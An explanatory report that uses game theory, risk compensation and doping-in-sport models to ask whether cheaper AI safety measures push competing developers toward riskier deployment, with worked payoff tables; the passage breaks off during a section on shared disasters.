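# Whether cheaper safety measures intensify racing in competitive AI development

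## What does "cheaper safety" mean, and why might it make a race worse?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build and release more capable systems, some of which may endanger everyone, including the developers. A safety measure is anything that lowers the danger, such as a training method, a test before release, or a filter on what a system will answer. Cheaper safety measures would often make the world safer, but economists and AI policy researchers have described conditions under which they would not. A developer that faces less danger, or can avoid it at lower cost, may use a risky capability it would otherwise have left alone, and its rivals may do the same.

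Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive software for exploring models of AI competition, illustrates the problem with an imagined history. Safety researchers make a breakthrough that lets developers align many AI systems (make them act according to human values), though not all. The method reduces performance only slightly, and the researchers explain it to every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

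A system of the old kind is safer when built with the new method. But the companies use the breakthrough to build riskier systems and get ahead of one another, which can cancel the whole safety gain. This can happen even if no company is ignorant or careless, though it doesn't always happen. As Modeling Cooperation also points out, a company that already pushes performance about as far as it practically can has little room to push it further, so a safety improvement simply lowers the risk.

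### The race as a game

Game theory is the usual tool for this kind of problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses "game" to mean a situation in which someone can do the best for themselves only by anticipating what others will do. The players are the people or organisations making the choices, and a payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player.

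Suppose two AI developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100, perhaps the leading place in a new market. Each has a risky capability that would help it win, and must either deploy it or hold (not use it) without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is 50. If only one deploys, it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Deploying costs the deployer 10, which covers both its safety measures and its own expected losses from accidents. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

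| | B holds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A deploys** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B holds, A gets 70 by deploying and 50 by holding. If B deploys, A gets 40 by deploying and 20 by holding. Deploying is therefore A's dominant choice (the better one whatever B does), and the same is true for B. So both deploy, and each gets 40. This outcome, called universal deployment below, is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A switched to holding, for example, it would drop from 40 to 20. Both would prefer the top left cell, where both hold and each gets 50, but either could then get 70 by deploying.

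A game of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with such a game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which a prosecutor puts two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Only the order of the payoffs matters (here 70, 50, 40, 20), and each player needs to know only its own. The argument assumes that the game is played once and that the players have no way to make a binding agreement.

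If deploying costs 40 instead of 10, a developer that deploys alone gets 40, less than the 50 it would get if both held. If its rival deploys, it gets 10 by deploying too and 20 by holding. Holding is therefore dominant, so both developers hold and each gets 50. If better or cheaper safety measures then lower the cost from 40 to 10, both deploy and each gets only 40, because each bears the cost of 10 while their advantages cancel out. This is the simplest way cheaper safety can make a race worse. The effect depends on where the cost starts and ends. A further fall from 10 to 5 would change neither developer's choice and would save each of them 5.

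*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology while a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too, so neither has a dominant choice and the firms face a coordination problem. In this model, a safer technology could lead each firm to continue regardless of its rival, when it would otherwise have stopped if its rival did.

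### Four changes that share a name

In its plainest sense, "cheaper safety" means the same protection at a lower price. Suppose that, of the deployment cost of 10 in the example, 6 is the price of the safety measure and 4 is the deployer's own expected accident losses. If the price of the measure halves, deploying costs 3 less, but each deployed system is exactly as dangerous as before. Any extra deployment that results therefore increases expected accidents in proportion.

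If the measure instead stays at the same price but prevents half of the accidents that used to get through, the deployer saves 2, so its incentive to deploy grows by less than it did with the discount. The expected harm to everyone else from each deployment also halves. A policymaker who looks only at the deployer's costs would miss this reduction in harm to others and rank the discount as the bigger change.

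Prices can also fall for things that serve both safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between the two. Performance grows with its share of computing power raised to a power β. Safety, measured as the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, grows with its own share raised to a power α but falls as performance rises, at a rate set by θ. If a developer multiplies both purchases by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at one half, buying four times as much for each purpose halves the odds of safety when θ is 2 and raises them by about 41 percent when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the game numerically for two identical developers and found that cheaper computing power lowers the chance of a safe outcome whenever θ is greater than α/β,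 that is, whenever the added performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety spending raises it.

A third kind of saving concerns speed and performance. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what a developer gives up in performance, speed or money to make a system safe. Jensen and colleagues credit the idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and define it slightly more narrowly, as the extra cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on improving a model's alignment by adding synthetic text to its early training data, counts both the inconvenience of implementing a complex technique and the loss of general capability as part of the tax, and predicts that developers will adopt low-tax techniques more readily. Competition gives them a reason to do so, because according to the *International AI Safety Report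 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first.

A lower safety tax removes a reason to skip protection, but it also makes the protected system a stronger competitor. In the example of the two developers, suppose the only acceptable safety measure slows the system so much that a lone deployer wins just 55 percent of the time. Deploying then adds only 5 to a developer's expected prize and still costs 10, so both hold. If researchers remove the slowdown, the lone deployer's chance returns to 80 percent. Deploying now adds 30 at the same cost of 10, so both deploy.

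Lastly, "cheaper safety" can mean a lower chance of accident from the most capable version of a system. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that the best safety work for preventing a catastrophe makes a middling system much safer when its developer was going to deploy it anyway, and does nothing for the more powerful system that the developer was holding back out of fear. Work that makes the powerful system safer gives the developer a reason to release it. Trammell means this as one consideration among several. For instance, if plenty of people are already working on middling systems, extra work there may only replace what someone else would have done.

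These changes can have opposite effects on racing even within one model, though either could fairly be called progress in AI safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the threshold. A lower chance of disaster at any given distance beyond the threshold favours racing, because the firms have less to fear. A faster-rising threshold favours pacing, in which the firms keep level with the threshold. The faster rise makes a race somewhat less dangerous, but it also lets firms that pace themselves advance nearly as fast as firms that race, and under the model's assumptions about risk the second effect is larger.

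### Risk compensation, moral hazard and crowding out

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety made the idea famous. Suppose people do something dangerous 100 times a year with a 10 percent chance of an accident each time, so they have 10 accidents a year on average. A new measure then cuts the chance to 5 percent. If they now do it 150 times a year, accidents fall to 7.5 and the compensation is partial. If they do it 200 times, there are 10 accidents again and the compensation is full. Writers usually reserve the term risk homeostasis for this case. If they do it 300 times, accidents rise to 15 and the compensation is more than full.

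Trammell uses aeroplanes to illustrate more than full compensation. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Few people would regret that aeroplanes became safer, however. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is arguably an example in AI. It makes models more reliable, so it may be making some companies comfortable with releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. This is a conjecture, and he says he does not know whether the effect is large in AI.

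Risk compensation can occur without competition. Trammell derives it for a single laboratory that weighs the benefits of a more capable system against the chance of a catastrophe. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition gives companies a further reason to trade a safety gain for performance, because they will accept more risk to beat their rivals.

Moral hazard is a different problem, in which somebody takes too much risk because part of the harm will fall on others. A driver with generous insurance may park carelessly even though parking has become no safer. Many of the possible harms from AI would fall on outsiders. Competing developers also impose risk on each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each bear only part of the danger their own speed creates, because a catastrophe at one would destroy what all of them have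 at stake. A developer that bore every loss itself could still respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, but it would consider all of the harm when deciding how much to take. When moral hazard is also present, the developer weighs its own benefit against only part of the harm.

Crowding out happens when a developer cuts its own safety work because others are supplying it. Suppose a company plans 10 units of safety work and outside researchers then provide 4 units for free. If the company cuts its own effort to 6, the total is still 10, and the public is no safer, although the company has not built or released anything more dangerous. In risk compensation, the company keeps up its own safety work but pushes capability further. Both could happen at once, and they might look alike from outside, because in either case the accident rate does not fall as much as the researchers had hoped.

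Either response takes time. Trammell points out that if a laboratory settles its plans before outsiders add safety work, the chance of a catastrophe falls by the full effect of that work, but if the outsiders go first, the laboratory can adjust its plans to offset the gain. Real development mixes the two, so a safety measure may reduce the risk for a while before anyone offsets it.

### More deployers, more capable systems or earlier dates

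"Intensify racing", like "cheaper safety", can mean more than one thing. In the table, it means that more rivals deploy, with the number rising from zero to the maximum of two. In Modeling Cooperation's story, everybody deploys both before and after the breakthrough, but the companies use the safety gain to make their systems more capable, and the risk returns to its original level. A measure can have one of these effects without the other. A cheap safety test might bring a cautious second company into a market with a system no more powerful than the first company's. A better method of controlling very capable systems might leave the number of companies unchanged but make each willing to release a more capable system.

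Racing can also mean deploying sooner. Gan models how much competition might shorten the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through it in 18 months, but a common rule on how much computing power each may put into research would stretch it to 69 months. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories choose that pace. He also holds safety effort fixed, so the difference reflects the effect of competition on speed and doesn't show how laboratories would react if safety became cheaper.

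Each meaning carries a different danger. Another deployer is another possible source of accidents, and a more capable system may make each accident more likely or more severe. It is harder to tell whether an earlier date raises or lowers the risk. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger that remains at that level. With his baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If laboratories learned nothing more about safety over time, the longer exposure would count against slowing down.

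## When does deploying become the best choice whatever the rival does?

When the prize is 100 and a lone deployer has an 80 percent chance of winning, two developers both deploy if deploying costs 10 and both hold if it costs 40. Their best choice switches at some cost in between, which we can find with algebra. Let V be the prize and a the advantage, meaning how much deploying raises a developer's chance of winning. If both developers make the same choice, each wins with probability 1/2, while a lone deployer wins with probability 1/2 + a and its rival with 1/2 − a. Deploying has a private cost k, which again includes the deployer's own expected accident losses. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

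| | B holds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | V/2, V/2 | (1/2 − a)V, (1/2 + a)V − k |
| **A deploys** | (1/2 + a)V − k, (1/2 − a)V | V/2 − k, V/2 − k |

If B holds, deploying changes A's payoff from V/2 to (1/2 + a)V − k, because A gains a lead. If B deploys, deploying changes A's payoff from (1/2 − a)V to V/2 − k, because it cancels B's lead. The change is aV − k in both cases, so deploying is dominant exactly when k is below the cost threshold aV, and holding is dominant when k is above it. For any positive k below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

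With V = 100 and a = 0.3, deploying is the best choice whatever the rival does when k is below 30. At k = 35, a developer gets 45 by deploying and 50 by holding if its rival holds, and 15 by deploying and 20 by holding if its rival deploys, so both hold. At k = 25, deploying raises its payoff from 50 to 55 if the rival holds and from 20 to 25 if the rival deploys. Both therefore deploy and get 25 each, although each would get 50 if both held.

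A larger prize or advantage can have the same effect as a lower cost. Suppose k stays at 35. If the market grows until V is 120, the threshold rises to 36 and both developers deploy. If V stays at 100 but the capability improves until a is 0.4, the threshold rises to 40 and they also deploy. So if developers start using a risky capability soon after a new safety measure appears, the reason may be that the prize has grown in the meantime, rather than the measure itself.

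### When the gain depends on the rival's choice

In the basic game, deploying is worth aV whether or not the rival deploys, but in practice its value would often depend on what the rival does. A lone deployer might set the standards for a whole industry, a benefit that two deployers would have to share. Or the only developer that holds might lose its investors as well as the contest. Let g0 be the gain from deploying if the rival holds, and g1 the gain if the rival deploys, both before subtracting k. Deploying is dominant if k is below both gains, and holding is dominant if k is above both. If k is between the two gains, the outcome depends on which gain is larger.

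| Private cost k | If g1 is larger | If g0 is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Above both gains | Both hold | Both hold |
| Between them | Both hold, or both deploy | Exactly one deploys |
| Below both gains | Both deploy | Both deploy |

If g0 = 20, g1 = 40 and k = 30, a developer loses 10 by deploying when its rival holds and gains 10 by deploying when its rival deploys. Each developer does best by matching the other, so both holding and both deploying are equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, and some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma.

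Cheaper safety can matter even when it doesn't make deploying the best choice whatever the rival does. If a developer thinks its rival will deploy with probability q, deploying is the better choice when q is above (k − g0)/(g1 − g0). This threshold is 75 percent at k = 35 and 25 percent at k = 25. Both developers could still safely hold at k = 25 if they trusted each other, but they would need much more trust than at k = 35.

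If the gains are reversed, with g0 = 40 and g1 = 20, then at k = 30 each developer wants to do the opposite of its rival, as in the game of chicken. Exactly one deploys, though the payoffs don't determine which. (Each could also deploy with a probability of one half, so both or neither might deploy.) As the cost falls from 50 to 30 to 10, the number of deployers rises from zero to one to two.

Rivals may also have different thresholds. Suppose A values the prize at 100 and B values it at 80, with an advantage of 0.3 for both. A's threshold is 30 and B's is 24, so at a cost of 27 only A deploys. In a stag hunt, a player that deploys whatever its rival does can lead the rival to deploy too. If k is 30 and A's gains are both 35, A deploys whatever B does. B, with g0 = 20 and g1 = 40, would hold if A held, but deploys because A does.

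### The same game in sport

Economists worked out much of this structure by studying doping in sport. Interest in doping as a prisoner's dilemma goes back to Breivik (1987). *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, 2004) developed that work into a set of simple two-player games, and *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) restates the central one. Two equally good athletes compete for a prize, and an athlete who dopes alone is certain to win. An athlete who dopes is exposed with probability r, and exposure costs the athlete c. Both dope if the prize is greater than 2rc. This is the basic game with an advantage of 1/2 and a private cost of rc.

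Haugen warned in 2004 that ineffective anti-doping work can leave everybody worse off. With a prize of 100, for instance, the expected loss from doping must exceed 50 to deter anyone. If testing raises that loss from 10 to 40, both athletes still dope, and each expects to lose 30 more.

In the 2023 paper, Haugen extends the argument to training, diets and better running shoes, but doubts that it applies to ordinary markets. The argument requires a prize worth more than twice the cost, and profits in a competitive market are seldom that high. This is a good reason not to assume that every industry faces a prisoner's dilemma, but it is weaker where a few winners take most of the rewards, as in elite sport and perhaps among leading AI developers.

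AI also has more than two serious competitors. In *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013) studied larger fields of equal athletes, still assuming that any doped athlete beats any clean one. They found that if each step up the ranking is worth the same amount, either everybody dopes or nobody does. With other prize structures, some may dope while others stay clean. Suppose three athletes compete for prizes of 60, 30 and 0. Doping gains an athlete 30 however many of the others dope, so all three dope if it costs less than 30 and none do if it costs more. If the winner takes the whole 90, doping gains an athlete 60 when both rivals are clean, 45 when one dopes and 30 when both do. One athlete then dopes at a cost of 50, two at 40 and three at 20. So when most of the reward goes to the winner, AI developers may start deploying one at a time as the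 cost of deploying falls.

Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, returned to two athletes but made one of them the favourite. Let f be how much the favourite's chance of winning rises if only the favourite dopes, and u the corresponding rise for the underdog. Berentsen assumes that u is at least as large as f, and measures the cost of doping as a share of the value of winning. Both athletes dope if this share is below f, and neither does if it is above u. In between, the favourite wants to dope only if the underdog does, to cancel the underdog's large gain, while the underdog wants to dope only if the favourite doesn't. No fixed pair of choices suits them both, so each dopes with some probability.

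For example, suppose the favourite wins 70 percent of the time when both are clean, and a lone doper always wins. Then f is 0.3 and u is 0.7. If doping costs 48 percent of the value of winning, the favourite dopes 55 percent of the time and the underdog 45 percent. Although the favourite dopes more often, it wins only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if neither could dope. In general, the favourite dopes more often than the underdog if the cost of doping, as a share of the value of winning, is below the average of f and u. It wins less often than in a clean contest if that share is above √(fu).

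In this middle range, the two players' probabilities of doping add up to one in Berentsen's formulas. As doping gets cheaper, the favourite dopes more often and the underdog less, but the expected number of dopers stays at one until the cost falls below f and both dope. A cheaper safety measure could likewise change which developer takes the risk before it changes how many do. This would require that the capability help the weaker developer more and that each developer choose without seeing the other's choice.

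*Doping in Contest-Like Situations* (Kräkel, 2005) models two athletes of unequal ability who first decide whether to dope and then how hard to train. Performance depends on ability, training, luck and a fixed boost d from the drug. A test catches a doped athlete with probability θ. An athlete who fails the test gets nothing, and a rival who passes takes the winner's prize.

Three effects then influence the decision to dope. The likelihood effect is the better chance of winning that the drug gives an athlete who isn't caught. The windfall-profit effect favours staying clean, because a clean athlete collects the winner's prize whenever the test catches the rival, while a doped one might fail the test too. The cost effect is the change in how hard both athletes train. They train hardest when a contest is close, so both train less if the favourite dopes and widens the gap, and more if the underdog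 dopes and narrows it, as will often happen.

Kräkel derives an exact condition for cases where the drug's boost matters more than the risk of detection. Let w₁ and w₂ be the prizes for winning and losing, and D the favourite's lead in ability. F(x) is the favourite's chance of winning with a total lead of x, and ΔC is the extra training cost that the underdog bears by doping when the favourite is already doped. Both athletes dope in equilibrium if and only if

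(w₁ − w₂)(1 − θ)[F(D + d) − (1 − θ)F(D)] > θw₁ + ΔC.

The left side is the likelihood effect, and the right side adds the windfall and cost effects. The condition describes the underdog's choice, because the favourite is willing to dope in a wider range of cases. Both athletes stay clean only if neither would gain by doping alone. To find whether an athlete would gain, multiply the increase in their chance of winning, after allowing for detection, by the gap between the prizes. The result must be less than θw₂ plus any rise in training costs. A smaller gap between the prizes therefore discourages doping, though it also discourages training. Kräkel concludes that favourites are generally more likely to dope, since doping improves their chances and saves them effort.

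The windfall effect has a counterpart in AI. If a rival's system fails and ruins only the rival, a developer that held back may take over the market. That possibility lowers g1 and makes holding more attractive when the rival deploys, but it doesn't arise if the failure ruins everyone.

The risk of detection depends on someone's choice to test. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) models a sports organiser who decides whether to test athletes, and customers who leave after a doping scandal. The organiser doesn't test for fear of losing customers, so the athletes dope. The customers' threat to leave is meant to deter doping, but it makes doping less risky for the athletes.

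Norms can change the type of game. *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game Reconsidered* (Eber, 2008) adds fair play to Haugen's model, which in some cases turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For example, an athlete might take less pleasure in beating a clean rival with drugs, which lowers g0, but feel no such scruple against a rival who dopes. In the stag hunt, both athletes prefer the equilibrium in which neither dopes, but doping is the safer choice for an athlete who can't tell what the other will do.

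### Is AI competition a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the dispute about AI is over how bad a shared disaster would be and who could still cause one once a rival has deployed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c from disaster. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the other country does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

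With A − B = 100 and x = 0.2, the threshold is 30, as in the basic game, but the games differ above it. At c = 35, a country that accelerates alone loses 5. If its rival has accelerated, both bear the disaster cost anyway, and accelerating too gains it 30. So g1 is larger than g0, and the countries may both hold back or both accelerate. This assumes that a second accelerated programme adds no danger, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might add some. If it added another 35 to the disaster cost, accelerating would lose 5 whatever the rival did, and holding back would again be dominant.

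Abraham and colleagues also model a race that can last many rounds, where p is the probability that nobody reaches the goal in a given round. If each country commits to one pace throughout, both can hold back when (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c is less than p/(1 − p) times the extra interim return a country gets from developing normally rather than accelerating alone. With c = 25 and p = 0.9, an extra return of about 0.56 per round is enough. If the faster country earns more along the way, as a company with a better product might, repeating the race makes restraint harder.

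Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma. If there is a real chance that the attempt leads to war, an uncontrolled system or political upheaval at home, both states would rather neither built it, but each would still want to build it if the other did.

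*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the chance of losing control must be before building alone is worse than nobody building. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, L the harm of losing control of it, and p the chance of losing control. If nobody builds, each side gets zero. A side that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pL, which is negative when p is above W/(W + L). Above that threshold the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to build if the other builds. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

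The essay uses this formula to argue that an agreement not to build is feasible, but the formula also implies that making AI safer could make deploying dominant, even if today's race is a stag hunt. Suppose disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good, and researchers cut the chance of losing control from 12 to 8 percent. Building alone then goes from an expected loss of 0.2W to an expected gain of 0.2W, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

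*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the opposing case from the writers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Ash argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can build them without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it would be the same act. He therefore thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. In the essay's model, the threshold is that high only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. A commenter replied that victory might be worth a great deal, since it could mean living indefinitely rather than dying of old age. The author doubted that government leaders think this way but conceded that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma at levels of danger where governments would still be in a stag hunt.

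Aschenbrenner worries that a country a few months behind could stay behind for good, which would make any treaty unstable. The harm from losing doesn't affect the crossover, which compares building alone with nobody building. But greater harm raises g1, so a smaller suspicion that the rival is building in secret is enough to justify building too. His objection is therefore a reason not to rely on trust, even if the race is a stag hunt.

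The essay also assumes that whoever builds first settles the outcome, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. If a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause the disaster, then at high enough risk each side would do best to hold off, whatever the other did. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides might prefer a race to a pause when the risk is very low.

None of these calculations includes a clear leader. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give a leading and a lagging state separate thresholds, one for when the rival pauses and one for when it races. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure from expert surveys, and vary how bad that catastrophe would be. If it is bad enough, both states pause. If it matters less than the fear of falling behind, both race, most readily when they are nearly level.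 Under some conditions they could settle on either both pausing or both racing, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think that rising concern about AI is making a mutual pause more plausible, but they concede that the scope for one currently looks limited.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, objects to the word "race". She argues that the fact that AI developers are hurrying doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest, since people may play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares the developers to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

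Her distinction matters most when a developer claims that competition leaves it no choice, since that is true only if deploying is its best choice whatever the rival does. But what developers do depends on the payoffs they believe they face. A developer that underestimates the danger may treat deploying as dominant when it isn't, and a rival with a more accurate view may then have good reason to deploy too. A safety measure could have this effect even if it didn't work, as long as developers believed it did.

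## When does universal deployment leave people worse off?

The two developers' joint payoff is V if both hold and V − 2k if both deploy. With V = 100 and a = 0.3, the developers switch from holding to deploying when k falls below 30.

| Private cost k | What both developers do | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Hold | 100 |
| 25 | Deploy | 50 |
| 5 | Deploy | 90 |
| 0 | Deploy | 100 |

When k falls below the threshold, the developers' joint payoff drops by 2aV, in this example from 100 to 40. It then rises by 2 for each further fall of 1 in k. A cut from 35 to 25 therefore lowers the joint payoff by 50, and a later cut from 25 to 5 raises it by 40. A cut from 50 to 35 changes nothing, because neither developer deploys at either cost. So cheaper safety harms the developers only if the cut crosses the threshold. Further cuts reduce the harm, and eliminate it if deploying becomes free.

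*The peculiar economics of doping in sports* (Tietzel and Muller, 2003) describes the same waste among athletes. Only one can win, so the others get nothing for what they spent on drugs, and the winner would probably have won if everybody had stayed clean. In Berentsen's model of unequal rivals, neither the favourite nor the underdog ever has a higher expected payoff with the drug available than without it.

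With unequal rivals, however, the loss can come in two steps. In the earlier case, doping alone adds 30 percentage points to the favourite's chance of winning and 70 to the underdog's. If winning is worth 100, the underdog starts doping when the cost falls just below 70, and the joint payoff drops from 100 to 30. The payoff climbs back towards 70 as the cost approaches 30, then falls to 40 when the favourite starts doping too.

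Universal deployment wastes little when deploying costs little. In *Why Athletic Doping Should Be Banned* (2012), the philosopher Eric Chwang argues that sports leagues should ban doping because it harms athletes without giving any of them a lead. He accepts that this argument doesn't apply to drugs that are safe and cheap, but he doubts that many drugs would stay safe. Small doses of EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, can be harmless, but athletes free to use it would keep raising the dose to stay competitive until it became dangerous. If AI developers likewise moved on to riskier capabilities, k would rise again and the recovery in the table might not last.

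### When the capability is useful in itself

So far, we have assumed that deploying is valuable to a developer only as a way to win. Chwang contrasts athletes with musicians, some of whom take beta-blockers to calm their nerves before a concert. Listeners and performers care how good the playing is as well as who plays best, so the drug could be worthwhile even if every musician took it. Similarly, an AI capability might lower a developer's costs or bring in new customers even if its rival has it too.

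Let b be the benefit each deployer gets apart from winning. Deploying is now dominant when k is below b + aV. If both deploy, their joint payoff is V + 2b − 2k, which is less than V only when k is above b. Universal deployment therefore harms the developers when k lies between b and b + aV.

With b = 20, the harmful range runs from 20 to 50. Cutting the cost from 55 to 45 lowers the joint payoff from 100 to 50, while cutting it from 55 to 15 takes it below the harmful range and raises the joint payoff to 110. A larger b moves the range upwards but leaves its width at aV, the value to a developer of a lead that its rival will cancel.

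*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with such a benefit. In each round, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. In either case, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. If unsafe play carried no risk, each player would expect 68 when both always play unsafely and 59 when both always play safely, so the benefit b is 9. But unsafe play also builds up a chance of losing everything. Once that chance exceeds 9/68, about 13 percent, both would do better if both played safely.

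A harmful range can also arise without a contest for a prize. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps the whole saving in labour costs, but the workers it lays off buy less from every firm. Suppose automating a task reduces demand by 10 and two firms share the loss equally. Each firm then automates if it saves more than 5 per task, but the two firms together gain only if the saving is more than 10. At a saving of 6, both automate everything and each loses 4 per task. With ten firms, each bears a tenth of the loss it causes, so the harmful range runs from 1 to 10.

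This all-or-nothing result assumes that every task is equally easy to automate. If each further task is harder than the last, the firms may gain from some automation but still do too much of it. With the paper's illustrative numbers and a very large number of firms, they automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. Competing firms could therefore be better off than if nobody automated, but still miss much of what they would gain from the best amount of automation.

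### Effects on outsiders

Deployment also affects people who are not in the race. Let x be the net effect of each deployment on them, positive if they gain and negative if they lose. Universal deployment changes social welfare by 2(b + x − k), so it benefits society when k is below b + x. But the developers still deploy whenever k is below b + aV. The table again uses b = 20 and aV = 30.

| Effect on outsiders (x) | Universal deployment is good for society if | Developers deploy if | Result |
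|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | k is below 60 | k is below 50 | Too little deployment between 50 and 60 |
| 30 | k is below 50 | k is below 50 | No harmful range |
| 0 | k is below 20 | k is below 50 | Harmful between 20 and 50 |
| −10 | k is below 10 | k is below 50 | Harmful between 10 and 50 |
| −25 | Never | k is below 50 | Harmful at every cost below 50 |

The harmful range disappears when x is at least aV. If x is greater than aV, there can be too little deployment, because developers ignore the benefits to others. Cheaper safety that leads them to deploy then raises social welfare. With x = 40, for instance, a fall in k from 55 to 45 raises it by 30. If x is below −b, universal deployment is harmful even when it costs the developers nothing.

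Sport shows how much can depend on x. Haugen argues that training traps athletes in the same way as doping. But spectators benefit from training. Chwang thinks they would lose interest in baseball if the players never practised, and he counts this as a reason to allow training even though it takes athletes a great deal of effort. Doping may have the opposite effect on outsiders. Buechel and colleagues point out that athletes are often role models, and that sport becomes uninteresting if they systematically break the rules.

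Some evidence suggests that users gain a lot from AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, used online choice experiments to estimate how much US adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across all users, that implies a benefit of $172 billion a year, well above estimated US revenues from generative AI. But the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users get most of the benefit. The figures also compare today's chatbots with no chatbots. One more risky capability could be worth much less, and a full estimate of x would subtract the harm to everyone else.

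A negative x can lead to too much deployment even without a race, so slowing the race would not remove this kind of harm. For a developer with no rival, aV is zero, but the developer still deploys when k is between b + x and b. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a single firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attack. With one set of values in the paper's formulas, the firm deploys 4 units. If a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, society would do best with about 2.3 units and slightly more security spending.

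Taxpayers are outsiders too, and they may pay for cheaper safety. In the basic game, with b and x both zero, suppose deploying costs 35 per developer and the government pays 10 of it. Both developers deploy at a private cost of 25 each and get 50 between them, while taxpayers pay 20. The total is 30, compared with 100 if both had held. If the government paid the full 35, the developers would get 100 and taxpayers would lose 70, so the total would still be 30. A larger subsidy restores the developers' payoff but doesn't reduce the loss to society, because it doesn't lower the actual cost of making the system safe.

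When x is below −b, even a genuine fall in the cost of safety can't make universal deployment worthwhile for society, but a more effective safety measure might. With b = 20 and x = −25, deployment lowers social welfare by 5 per developer that deploys, even at k = 0. If a new measure halves the harm to outsiders, x rises to −12.5, and universal deployment benefits society if k is below 7.5.

### A disaster that hits both developers

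A developer's accidents can also harm its rival. Suppose deployment affects payoffs only through the contest and the risk of accidents. Each deployment independently has a chance p of causing an accident, which gives each developer a loss of 250. Both still receive their payoffs from the contest, and a second accident adds no further loss.

If B holds, deploying raises A's expected prize by 30 and its expected loss from disaster by 250p. If B deploys, A's deployment adds less danger because B may cause the disaster anyway. A's deployment then raises the chance of disaster by p(1 − p) and A's expected loss by 250p(1 − p).

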